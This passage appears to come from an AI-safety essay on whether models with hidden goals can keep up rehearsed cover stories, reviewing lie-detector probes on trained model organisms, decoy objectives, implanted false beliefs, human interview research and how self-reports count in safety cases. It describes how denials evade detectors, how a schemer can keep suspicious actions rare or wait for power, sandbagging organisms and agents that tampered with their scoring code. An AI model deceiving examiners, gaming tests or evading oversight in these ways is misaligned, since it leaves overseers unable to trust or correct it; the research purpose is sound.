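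The table doesn't show whether training made the lies harder to detect, because the organisms also lie about different things. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the lie's subject, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 the instructions for the gender secret without any fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector scored 0.50 and 0.51. They couldn't detect this kind of lie even without training, so their poor results on the trained gender organisms are little evidence about the effect of training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when the lie came from instructions and did worse when it came from fine-tuning. This is the study's only clear evidence that training itself hid a lie from a detector, and it comes from one kind of secret.

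One possible reason is that the rehearsal partly covered the probe's question. The instructions behind the gender organisms told the model to keep up its denial even if the user pressed it. "Did you lie?" is an obvious way to press it, so the fine-tuned model may have had something like a scripted answer to the question the probe relies on.

### A better probe on the same models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported much better results on seven of the same organisms in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), four months after the Institute's study. They trained their probes on 152,980 conversations, about half of which contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the text or a well-known fact. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Their most elaborate probe reads six layers of the network and every token of the last exchange.

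They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. It denied having any of these goals, so only its denial of the hidden goal was a lie. They then removed the reasoning from the text, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

The ranking score was between 0.90 and nearly 1.00 for five of the eight organisms they tested, including one they had built themselves. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms and 0.63 for the one that gets maths wrong. The median was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the Institute's Did-You-Lie probe. These scores aren't directly comparable with the Institute's balanced accuracies, because a ranking score doesn't depend on a cut-off.

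Some of the improvement may come from easier cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor could detect from the reasoning, and only the honest denials that it didn't flag. They also used only Qwen 3.6, in which the hidden beliefs had carried over to new tasks more often. But the probe had no access to the reasoning, so it must have picked up some trace of the lie elsewhere in the network.

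A much simpler method worked about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared how likely it was to give the admitting reply and the denying reply. The median ranking score was also 0.91. The organisms were relatively more likely to admit a lie after they had told one, even though they had been denying it a moment before. Training had made the denial itself reliable, but it hadn't made the model answer the follow-up question as an honest model would.

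The probe might have been responding to a familiar topic rather than to lying. Every lie was about the goal that the organism had practised denying, while the honest denials were about goals that played no part in its training. Researchers could test this by training an organism to give an equally well-practised denial that is true.

Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues' own organism partly answer this objection. The organism steers business customers towards renting computing power from a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With users on the free plan, it behaves like the original model. When its instructions described the user as a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of its false denials and 2% of its honest answers. When they described the user as being on the free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials of the same goal. The topic and the weights were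 the same in both cases, so familiarity with the topic can't be the whole explanation. But the model had been deliberately trained to stay close to its original behaviour with free users, so it may not have treated the topic as familiar there.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when talking to a free user, the model in some sense believes it doesn't have the goal. If so, its denial to that user is sincere and no lie detector should flag it, even though the same model would still steer a business customer to Bird Labs.

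Hollinsworth and colleagues give a similar explanation for the model organism that gets maths wrong. In the Institute's tests, on nearly every new maths question, it reasoned about underperforming. But the probe could barely tell its false denials from honest ones, and they think this is because the model doesn't necessarily believe that it underperforms when someone simply asks. After they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the probe's ranking score rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Results from a separate tool for describing a model's internal values also supported their explanation.

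This is plausible, since a model could easily have a habit that it can't report when it isn't acting on it. But the test with the example is less convincing than it looks, because once the conversation contains an example of the behaviour, the denial contradicts the text, and the probe was trained on exactly that kind of falsehood. It is also risky to explain a detector's failures by saying that the model had no belief to detect, because without independent evidence about the belief, no result could count against the detector.

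The two studies suggest that about 2,000 practice questions can hide a false denial from some detectors but usually not from a good one. They provide less evidence about a denial that a model has completely memorized. The training examples for all seven of the Institute's organisms had the model reason about its secret before denying it, so the model practised the truth along with the lie. A real product whose training rewarded only the denial might retain much less of the truth for a detector to find.

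### A second story in reserve

A liar can also prepare a second story in case the first fails. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested this in *Spilling the Beans*. They gave a model an ordinary task and a hidden objective, such as booking flights only on one airline even though its flights cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. In some runs they also gave it a "decoy objective", a plausible and innocent one to mention if it let slip that it was pursuing something else.

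The researchers wanted to know whether they could train a model to be honest under this kind of pressure. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered school-level questions, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. None of the examples involved a hidden objective. They questioned the model after it had worked on four different tasks.

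Without the honesty training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. After the training, it almost always admitted to having one, and it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Li and colleagues also split each objective into three details and counted how many the model revealed. The original model revealed none, and the retrained one revealed 28% to 100% of them, depending on the task.

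The decoys made little difference to the retrained model. On three of the four tasks, it revealed as many true details as before, and it mentioned the decoy in only 10% to 32% of interrogations. Decoys worked better against a method that starts the model's reply for it, with words such as "My secret objective is". Li and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 without honesty training. When there was no decoy, Claude completed the sentence with the true objective and revealed every detail. With a decoy, it mentioned the decoy in at least 97% of interrogations, and the share of true details fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks. It often invented details early on, then told the truth in its last answer.

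Li and colleagues also tested the retrained model only as an auditor. The original GPT-4.1 carried out the task, and the retrained model then answered questions about the record as if it had done the work. It still revealed much more than the original model did, but the honesty training was no longer robust to the decoys.

An admission of something minor is therefore weak evidence that the model has nothing else to disclose. If the shopping assistant admitted that it slightly prefers suppliers with fast delivery, an examiner might think it candid and stop asking. Repeating the question helps only if the model gives the true answer more often than the decoy, as the retrained GPT-4.1 mostly did.

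These results may not carry over to goals that come from training. Both the hidden objective and the decoy were written in the model's instructions, so it could reread them and didn't need to have memorized either. It also hid the objective only because it was instructed to. The honesty training made the model somewhat less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with its instructions, it followed the instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the confessions may therefore have resulted from disobedience, though Li and colleagues doubt this was the main cause.

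Another of their experiments suggests when honesty training is likely to work. They picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, so that its belief differed from the truth. Training it to call its answers true or false according to the facts mostly didn't lead it to confess its hidden objectives, but it confessed much more often when they trained it according to what it believed. The training seems to have taught the model to report its beliefs. That could help with a guarded lie, in which the shopping assistant knows that it favours the supplier, but it would do little for a denial that had become a reflex or a sincere belief, because the assistant would have no contrary belief to report. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a model that learns a goal from examples of behaviour might pursue it without being able to put it into words.

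## What a memorized story still leaves to be worked out

The shopping assistant has one practised answer: it wants to find each customer the best product for the money. That covers "What do you want?" and close variants of the question. Practice speeds up the answers a liar has practised and does little for the rest, so at least four jobs remain:

- Answer unscripted questions. An examiner might ask whether the assistant would mind if the shop dropped the favoured supplier, and the practised sentence gives no answer.
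- Fit the story to new events. If the supplier doubles its prices and the assistant goes on recommending it, "best product for the money" needs some explaining.
- Act in line with the story. The assistant recommends products all day, and an examiner can compare those recommendations with what it claims to want.
- Decide when to drop the story. At some point the assistant has to put the supplier first, or the hidden goal achieves nothing.

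Carlsmith points out that a schemer might have to check repeatedly whether the time has come to act on its real goal. Its work suffers if it spends too much thought on checking, and training may penalise it for that, but waiting too long gives people time to fix the problem.

A liar can avoid this decision by following a fixed rule. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) describes an Al Qaeda training manual that police found in Manchester in 2000. The manual advises readers to practise answers to likely questions and to keep to the cover story even when interrogators produce evidence. Following the rule takes little thought, but it leads people to deny things the examiner can already prove.

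Interviewers can exploit such denials by asking about a topic before they reveal what they know. In an experiment Vrij and colleagues describe, interviewers trained in this method judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers. An examiner with the shopping assistant's sales records could first ask it how often it recommends each supplier. However, an honest model that couldn't see those records might also get the numbers wrong.

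### Two liars with the same story

The cost formula shows how much depends on q, the share of questions that have scripted answers. Suppose that two liars each face 2,000 questions and differ only in q. With the same invented values as before, including 1 unit for recalling an answer and 10 for making one up, their costs are:

| Illustrative units per question | q = 0.95 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
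| Recalling scripted answers | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Making up new answers | 0.5 | 4 |
| Deciding and holding back | 2 | 2 |
| Learning the story | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.55 | 6.7 |

Reducing the scripted share from 95% to 60% nearly doubles the total. Making up answers goes from 14% of the effort to 60%.

The effort varies from question to question, which the averages don't show. Leaving aside the effort of learning the story, a scripted answer takes either liar 3 units and an unscripted one takes 12. In a 20-question interview, the better-prepared liar faces one unscripted question and the other faces eight. That one question still takes the better-prepared liar four times as much effort as a scripted one, so an examiner who looked only at the average could miss the best chance of catching a slip.

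### Claims that have to agree

The effort needed to produce a new answer shouldn't stay fixed at 10 units, because each new claim has to agree with what the speaker has already said. If a story contains k claims, each could conflict with k − 1 others. Multiplying k by k − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Ten claims make 45 pairs, an eleventh adds ten more, and 20 claims make 190.

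Suppose each pair of a careless liar's claims has a 1% chance of being contradictory, independently of the other pairs. The chance of at least one contradiction is then 36% with 10 claims and 85% with 20.

This exaggerates the difficulty in one way, because many pairs of claims are unrelated. A claim about delivery times is unlikely to conflict with one about polite customers. But claims can agree in pairs and still conflict as a group. The assistant might say that it always recommends the cheapest kettle, that it recommended the Acme kettle, and that the Acme kettle wasn't the cheapest. Any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three.

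An honest speaker's story has just as many pairs of claims as a false one, but an honest speaker who remembers correctly doesn't have to check them, because true claims can't contradict each other.

### A lunch that never happened

A 2009 experiment by Vrij and colleagues shows how hard it can be for prepared liars to invent matching details. Some pairs had lunch together in a restaurant, and others only pretended they had. An interviewer questioned the partners separately, starting with general questions, such as what they had done in the restaurant, and then asking about place and time, such as where the closest diners had sat and who had finished eating first. The interviewer also asked each person to draw the restaurant's layout. Participants said afterwards that the spatial questions and the drawing had surprised them.

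When the researchers compared the partners' accounts, only the unexpected questions separated liars from truth tellers. According to a summary by the lawyers Bennett and Bennett (2009), answers to the spatial questions correctly classified 80% of liars and 60% of truth tellers, while the drawings correctly classified 75% of liars and 80% of truth tellers. If half the pairs are lying, overall accuracy is 70% for the spatial questions and about 78% for the drawings. If only one pair in ten is lying, most pairs that fail either test are honest.

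The lying partners failed because each had to make up the same detail without the other's help. An examiner couldn't easily recreate this problem by questioning two copies of the shopping assistant, because the copies share the same weights and may well invent the same answer to a question that neither has practised. Asking one copy about the same thing in different ways might work better. In another restaurant experiment that Vrij and colleagues mention, truth tellers' descriptions of the layout matched their own sketches better than liars' did.

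Interviewers don't necessarily notice these differences during the conversation. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) had 60 people do a task that involved collecting box files from across a university campus, while another 60 only pretended to have done it. Each person then answered questions they could expect, questions about how they had planned the task, or questions about details of place and time. Unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance, and an automated count of certain kinds of words differed little between liars and truth tellers.

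People who read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions had been unexpected, especially those about place and time. This result is more relevant to a language model, because the examiner can always keep a transcript and take as long as needed to compare the answers.

### Questions about opinions and plans

An interviewer can't test a false statement of goals by asking about physical details such as a seating plan, but Vrij and colleagues describe a technique for testing opinions that is more applicable. The interviewer first asks for reasons supporting the person's stated view, then asks the person to argue against it. People usually find it easier to think of reasons for what they believe. In an experiment on issues such as the war in Afghanistan, truth tellers gave longer answers when defending their stated view than when arguing against it, while liars' two answers were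 about equally long. Using this difference, the researchers correctly classified 75% of truth tellers and 78% of liars.

An examiner could ask the shopping assistant to argue for ranking products on value alone, and then for favouring one supplier. The length of its answers might reveal very little, because a language model can write fluently for almost any position. The examiner would probably have to look at the reasons themselves, for example to see whether those for favouring the supplier are unusually specific.

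Goals also resemble plans, and unexpected questions about plans have produced mixed results. Parkhouse and Ormerod describe a study by Sooniste and co-workers in which liars hid a mock crime behind a cover story. The liars described what they intended to do in as much detail as truth tellers, but gave less detail about how they had planned it. Similarly, CREST's *Interview Tactics*, a guide from a research centre on security threats, reports that liars gave more detail than truth tellers about outcomes and less about process.

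*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* found no such difference. Participants were preparing to install either a virus or a harmless presentation program on a network computer when someone stopped them and asked about their plans. Those with the virus used a cover story, but there was no evidence that their answers were less plausible or detailed than the others'. Perhaps they could describe most of their real plan and change only the name of the program. The shopping assistant could do something similar, because it does compare products for customers and only has to leave out its preference for one supplier.

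### Does a trained claim reach new questions?

A model that has practised a claim in answer to one set of questions won't necessarily apply it to others. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, by three methods:

- Prompting. They wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions and kept the one that worked best.
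- Editing. They made targeted changes to the weights to alter what the model associates with a particular subject.
- Document training. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents from a world in which the claim is true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers then set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, explain the safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers left out responses too ambiguous to judge.

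The edited models did poorly, often learning one aspect of the claim without its other consequences. Models trained on documents did much better. They used the claim in new tasks and in reasoning several steps away from it, except when it was blatantly false. The variety of the documents was a major reason for this. A model that has practised a false self-description only as rewordings of one sentence may therefore apply it to fewer new questions than a model that has learned it from many kinds of document.

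The prompted models also applied the false claims to new tasks, but often gave up the claims when another model argued against them. So a model can work out the consequences of a claim it doesn't firmly believe, at least while its instructions describe the claim. A model that tells guarded lies needs the same ability.

Document-trained models usually kept the claim through four rounds of argument, and also when the researchers told them that their training had been false. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Document training, the method that best combined use in new tasks with resistance to challenge, therefore seems to work by changing what the model believes. If training made the shopping assistant believe its false self-description, the assistant could answer many unscripted questions, but it would no longer be lying.

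The new belief isn't always consistent, though. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An examiner could try this on the shopping assistant by asking it what is wrong with a description of itself. The assistant might have practised answering questions about its goals but never correcting someone else's account of them.

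Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, and note that values and larger systems of belief may behave differently. False statements about goals also differ from those about ovens. If the shopping assistant wrongly believed it favoured no supplier, every new recommendation could be evidence against that belief. In the belief checks on model organisms, trained secrets also carried over to many new tasks, but not all.

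### Combining two learned facts

Some unscripted questions depend on two facts. Suppose training has taught the shopping assistant that it ranks products by a "value score" and, in separate examples, that the value score ignores delivery times. If an examiner asks whether its ranking takes delivery times into account, the assistant has to combine the two facts. If it answers immediately, it has to do this without writing down the intermediate step.

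In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts from fine-tuning unless they could write out their reasoning. They could combine two facts without writing it out when they had learned one from fine-tuning and the other from ordinary training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied the problem in a small network trained from scratch. The network learned 40,000 made-up facts and practised combining them in pairs, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a practice pair. After enough training, it could combine facts in new pairs as long as the second fact had appeared in other practice pairs. If it had learned the second fact only in isolation, it stayed near chance even though it knew both facts.

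The lower layers found the link between the two facts, but the upper layers couldn't use it to look up an isolated fact. When the network learned that fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into output. Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem by running the input through the same layers twice, which let the network use the same process for both steps. Accuracy on pairs with an isolated second fact then rose to between 54% and 97%, depending on the data and the type of network.

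If a cover story behaves the same way, practising each claim separately won't prepare the model for questions about what the claims imply together. But training wouldn't have to cover all 190 pairs in a story of 20 claims. In Zhang's network, it was enough for the second fact in a pair to appear in some other pair.

It is unclear how far this limits the best current models. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters scored only about 50% when they had to link two facts in their input, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over the other models. *Omanic* (2026) reports accuracy of about 60% on multi-step questions, even when the model could answer every step separately. But in *Think Fast* (2026), the best models reliably followed data through five or six steps without written reasoning. That makes a general inability to link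 facts unlikely, but it doesn't show that these models could link claims learned from fine-tuning.

An honest assistant might also fail to combine two true facts that it had learned separately, so this kind of failure isn't a sign of lying.

### A very short story to keep straight

Most of these difficulties shrink if the liar says very little. Vernham and colleagues report that truth-telling groups prefer to "tell it all", while lying groups prefer to "keep it simple" and prepare vague answers to avoid contradicting one another. The liars' statements are less detailed than honest ones but often just as consistent.

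"I want to be helpful" is about as simple as a cover story can get. It makes a single claim, so the story has no other claims it must agree with, and even a story with three claims has only three pairs to keep consistent. It also gives no date or place to check. Such vagueness might look suspicious in an account of a lunch, but it looks normal in a statement of goals because an honest model might say the same thing.

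The liar can also answer new questions by copying what an honest model would say. The shopping assistant is well practiced at this, because most of its work is what a helpful assistant would do anyway. If an examiner asks whether it would mind the shop dropping a supplier, it can say that would be fine as long as customers could still find good products. An honest assistant might also have to work out its answer on the spot, so the lie might take almost no extra effort.

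This means that the formula's 10 units is far too much for a new answer. If a new answer takes only 1 extra unit, the same as a recalled one, q no longer affects the total. Both liars then use 3.1 units per question, and asking more unscripted questions doesn't make the story harder to maintain.

This is the best reply to the claim that unexpected questions will expose a rehearsed liar, and it seems right for most questions about a model's general aims. The liar only needs to know how an honest model would answer, so it doesn't have to predict the questions. It may still have to hold back the truth, which takes most of the remaining effort. But evidence from people suggests that practice can remove much of the delay in denying a familiar truth, and a question about general values might not bring the supplier to mind at all.

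### When the two goals call for different actions

Copying an honest model works only while the hidden goal and the stated goal call for the same action. If the favoured supplier sells the best kettle for the money, the shopping assistant can recommend it and truthfully explain why. But if a rival sells a better kettle for less, recommending the rival's kettle fits the assistant's story but does nothing for the supplier. If the assistant recommends the supplier's kettle, it has no honest explanation to copy, because an honest assistant wouldn't have made that recommendation.

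Explaining the choice brings back much of the work that a short story avoids. The assistant might say it chose the supplier for fast delivery. An examiner can check that claim, and the assistant will need a different excuse when the rival delivers faster. Ten such excuses would again make 45 pairs to keep consistent. Carlsmith counts inventing excuses and keeping cover stories consistent as part of the extra work for a schemer that acts against people's interests while they still control it.

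An examiner can create these conflicts, for example by showing the assistant the same two kettles twice and swapping the suppliers' names. If the assistant recommends the same supplier both times, "I want to be helpful" doesn't explain the choice. The examiner would have to make sure the name didn't carry useful information, such as a reputation for reliable repairs.

A patient liar can keep such conflicts rare. Suppose the two goals call for different recommendations in 5% of sales, and the assistant favours the supplier in only a fifth of those. In 1% of sales, then, it makes a recommendation it can't honestly defend. An examiner who checked 100 randomly chosen sales would have a 37% chance of finding none of these. But the supplier would gain much less than if the assistant favoured it at every opportunity.

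If training rewarded the assistant for recommending the supplier, those recommendations could become as automatic as denying the preference. The assistant would then not have to decide when to favour the supplier, but nothing would stop it from doing so in the cases where an examiner was most likely to notice.

Some hidden goals require no suspicious action for a long time. A schemer that waits for power, like a spy who pretends to be loyal, does nothing that contradicts its self-description until an obvious opportunity arrives. Carlsmith notes that waiting is risky, because the opportunity might never come, or the model might first do so much useful work for people that they become able to prevent it from taking over.

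## What a consistent self-description is worth as evidence in a safety case

Suppose that over weeks of questioning, the shopping assistant answers quickly, never contradicts itself, and always says its goal is to find each customer the best product for the money. Its developer wants to cite this record in a safety case. The record's weight as evidence depends on how often a model with a hidden goal would produce the same record.

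### How much a pass changes the estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Before any questioning, the examiner puts the chance that a model has a hidden goal at 10%. An honest model passes 95% of the time, and a liar without a rehearsed story passes 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 855 of the 900 honest ones pass, and 30 of the 100 liars pass. So 30 of the 885 models that pass have a hidden goal, and a pass lowers the chance from 10% to about 3.4%.

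If all the models with hidden goals have rehearsed and pass 90% of the time, they make up 90 of the 945 models that pass. A model that passes then has a 9.5% chance of having a hidden goal, and the examiner has learned almost nothing from the test.

| Liars with a rehearsed story | Liars that pass | Chance of a hidden goal after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
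| Half | 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| All | 90% | 9.5% | 18% |

If r is the share of liars that have rehearsed, the chance that a model that passes is lying is (3 + 6r) / (88.5 + 6r). This is below 5% only if r is below a quarter. A developer claiming less than 5% therefore has to show that rehearsal is fairly unlikely, and the transcript of the questioning isn't enough to show that.

When a model is questioned about itself, a failure is more informative than a pass. Even if every lying model has rehearsed its answers, a failure nearly doubles the estimated probability that the model has a hidden goal, so questioning is still worth doing when a pass would provide little reassurance.

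Repeating the test helps less when some liars have rehearsed. If half of them have, three quarters of the liars that pass once are rehearsed, and they will probably pass again. After two passes, the chance that the model is lying is 5.2%, compared with 1.1% if no liars had rehearsed. The 5.2% figure is too low, because it treats a rehearsed liar's two results as independent, and a memorized answer tends to come out the same way each time.

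The example also assumes that every model with a hidden goal is lying about it. A model that believed its false self-description would presumably pass as often as an honest one. If all 100 models with hidden goals were like that, a model that passed would still have a 10% chance of having a hidden goal.

### Did training provide the answer?

The training records are the obvious place to look for evidence of rehearsal. They may show that training rewarded certain self-descriptions, for example because raters liked them, or that developers supplied the descriptions directly. Evidence of either should raise the examiner's estimate of r.

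Anthropic's Claude models are a well-documented example of a developer supplying a model's self-description. *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic says it plays a crucial role in training. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude also uses the document to write training data, some of which helps later models learn and understand it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its core values that wasn't in its instructions. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the account was part of Claude's training, and Anthropic later published a version over 35,000 tokens long.

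When asked about its values, a model trained like this will probably give an answer that resembles the document. Anthropic is trying to give Claude the values as well as the words, and if it has succeeded, the answer is true. But Claude would give much the same answer if training had taught it only the words.

An examiner could therefore count the same evidence twice. Suppose the examiner thinks that training on values usually works, and so starts with a 5% chance of a hidden goal instead of 10%. A self-description that matches the training document shouldn't lower the estimate much further, because the same training would probably have produced that self-description whether or not the model had a hidden goal.

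Asking the model whether it agrees with the document has the same problem. *Claude's Constitution*, by hugobowne, summarizes Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview and reports that all the models consistently endorsed honesty. It leaves open whether a model can both defer to people because of its training and genuinely endorse doing so.

A training record with no self-descriptions would be better evidence, but r would still be above zero. The internet contains plenty of text in which AI assistants describe themselves as helpful, and a model can copy what an honest assistant would say. Rewarding agreeable answers in general could also favour a denial that no one meant to teach.

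Training history can also be evidence about what a model believes. For example, Cooney and colleagues say that one can assume a model retains widely known facts from its original training, or argue that a particular kind of training is enough to instil a belief. They list this alongside evidence from behaviour and from a model's internals, and don't claim that any one of the three is sufficient.

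### Keeping the questions out of training

A developer can also make rehearsal less likely by not training on the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a tiny change to the weights would let a misaligned model pass.

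If the developer penalises the model for failing the test during training, the finished model will pass it, but the chance that the model is aligned probably stays at about 10%. Training will mostly have turned detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. Suppose the developer instead runs the test only after training, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea. Out of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

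The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the post describes the 10% as a judgement about how training would go. It compares the two methods to two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence he will ask for, so the first person to reach him may have looked up the translation.

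Keeping the test out of training doesn't help much if the test is poor or aligned models are rare. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. One commenter objects that the training ideas might nearly all work or nearly all fail, in which case starting again with another wouldn't help much.

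It may also be hard to keep self-descriptions out of training. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and that what developers leave out of training affects how well they can measure alignment. The shopping assistant's developer could hold back the question "What do you want?" but still train the assistant on thousands of conversations in which customers ask what it is for, so the held-back question would be new only in its wording.

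The developer can show that the model never practised these exact questions, but it is harder to show that it never practised the answer. Questions that go well beyond the training examples help, though good answers still wouldn't rule out a sincere false belief or a goal that the model won't act on until much later.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, which apply equally well to questioning. Under the "weak hope", a detector is one auditing tool among several, and can be useful even if it responds to something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour, rather than to lying itself. Under the "strong hope", it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

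They sketch how someone might argue for such a claim, using the goal of copying itself off its developer's servers as an example:

1. A red team builds a set of test conversations, some of which contain lies by models with hidden beliefs.
2. A blue team tries to catch the lies without flagging too many honest answers.
3. The results give an estimate of the detector's false negative rate, which is the share of lies it misses.
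4. Further assumptions link that rate to the model that the developer actually wants to deploy.

In the invented example, the false negative rate is the share of liars that pass. With a prior chance of 10%, a detector could miss 45% of liars and a pass would still bring the chance of a hidden goal down to 5%. If the prior chance were 50%, it could miss only 5% of them. The 45% sounds easy to achieve, but the rate has to hold for the kind of liar that the deployed model would be, and this is where Cooney and colleagues find gaps in the argument:

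- The red team has to show that its models believe the opposite of what they say. This is itself a form of lie detection, so the tests may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.
- A model might realise that someone is testing the detector and lie more clumsily than it would in deployment.
- The red team has less computing power and data than the developer of a leading model, so its liars may be easier to catch than those that full-scale training could produce.

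The last gap is similar to the objection about rehearsal. Test results from models that have practised a denial about 2,000 times may be weak evidence about a model that has practised it millions of times.

Cooney and colleagues don't expect that anyone can currently make this argument with high confidence. They conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but that the weak hope is plausible. FAR.AI's probe has since done better on some of the same models, though that doesn't close any of these gaps.

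Even if the strong hope came true, a confident claim about what a model believes might not be enough for a safety case. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has bad goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them honestly. However, they also suggest that the most dangerous models may have to know their own goals to follow a coherent plan across many conversations. Evidence about beliefs would be more useful for assessing such a model than for assessing a shopping assistant with a bad habit.

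### Where a self-report fits in a safety case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that a safety case for an AI system can use into four kinds, and illustrate them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber doesn't steal.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says that the diamond is safe.

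Clymer and colleagues don't list a system's own denial of bad goals as a safety argument. The closest category is trustworthiness, where a red team tries, among other things, to get the system to reveal bad goals. They call passing such tests necessary but insufficient, because the developer must also show that the good behaviour will continue in deployment. A system that was hiding bad goals until it could act on them could easily describe itself as harmless.

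Deference also relies on what an AI system says, but the system is a credible adviser assessing a separate set of systems. The developer first has to show that the adviser is competent and trustworthy. If the adviser were vouching for itself, the developer would be assuming the honesty that the argument was supposed to establish.

Clymer and colleagues also discuss a trustworthiness argument based on what a system believes. The developer finds out whether the system believes its actions are safe, then shows that the system is well informed enough for that belief to be reliable. A self-report can replace the first step only if it is honest. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no experiment had definitively located a model's beliefs.

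The argument that a false self-description takes effort to maintain also appears in their report. They suggest testing how thoroughly training removes unnecessary reasoning, such as deliberation about whether to misbehave. But training could remove that deliberation and still leave the hidden goal in place.

Their "testbeds" would help more directly. An evaluator builds one model that misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs and another that is more consistently harmless, and the developer has to tell them apart using inputs on which both behave the same. An examiner could do this with rehearsed liars, unrehearsed liars and honest models, and replace the invented pass rates of 90%, 30% and 95% with measured ones. Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of testbeds as moderate, because the method depends on the test models resembling the real one.

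Trustworthiness arguments will probably matter more over time. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects arguments from inability and control to fail eventually for sufficiently advanced systems, because both require the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. Developers would then have to show in their safety cases that a system capable of manipulating people won't do so, and they might be tempted to cite the system's description of itself.

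In some recent documents, developers use models' statements more cautiously than that. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a published report on the model's testing, Anthropic bases its summary of the model's alignment on behaviour and on analysis of its internals. Anthropic discusses the model's statements about itself under model welfare, describing it as unusually sceptical of its own self-reports and saying that it repeatedly asked for them to be verified. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that that model calls its own reports unreliable 97% of the time. An answer that consistent could come from training, so it is also weak evidence of self-knowledge.

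xAI's risk management framework comes closer to relying on what models say. Smith and colleagues note that it uses MASK, the honesty test whose fictional roles Gemini dropped so readily. Measuring a model's honesty is still different from believing its account of its goals.

### How far to discount a trained self-report

One reason to ignore trained self-reports almost entirely is that a sufficiently capable schemer would look much like an honest model from the outside. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this is a common argument for examining a model's internals, but add that claims about beliefs are hard to verify by any method, including follow-up questions. Using other models as judges may not help either. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that many of the evaluators for that card came from the same model family, so their agreement could reflect shared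 assumptions. If training had given the shopping assistant and its judge the same account of what a good assistant wants, the judge would probably find the assistant's answer convincing.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that people may take expensive action only if they can see what a model did, which is another reason to look for evidence beyond its self-description. The post is about evidence that a model is misaligned, but someone who doubts a safety case will probably also want to see records of the model's actions.

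Models do sometimes tell the truth about their own bad behaviour. *Misalignment classifiers* discusses agents that tampered with the code scoring their work instead of improving their solutions. The agents knew this was against the specification and could report it afterwards, which is evidence that someone who never asked would have missed. GPT-4.1 also confessed to hidden objectives much more often after honesty training, though those objectives were in its instructions.

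These examples justify asking the questions, because an honest model without a hidden goal would rarely admit to having one. But a denial isn't reassuring, because nearly every model would give one after the usual training. It is reasonable to discount a pass almost completely when the statement is polished and familiar, such as "I want to be helpful". Specific statements deserve more weight when an examiner can check them. If the shopping assistant says that it would recommend a rival's better kettle, the examiner can include that kettle among the options and see what it recommends.
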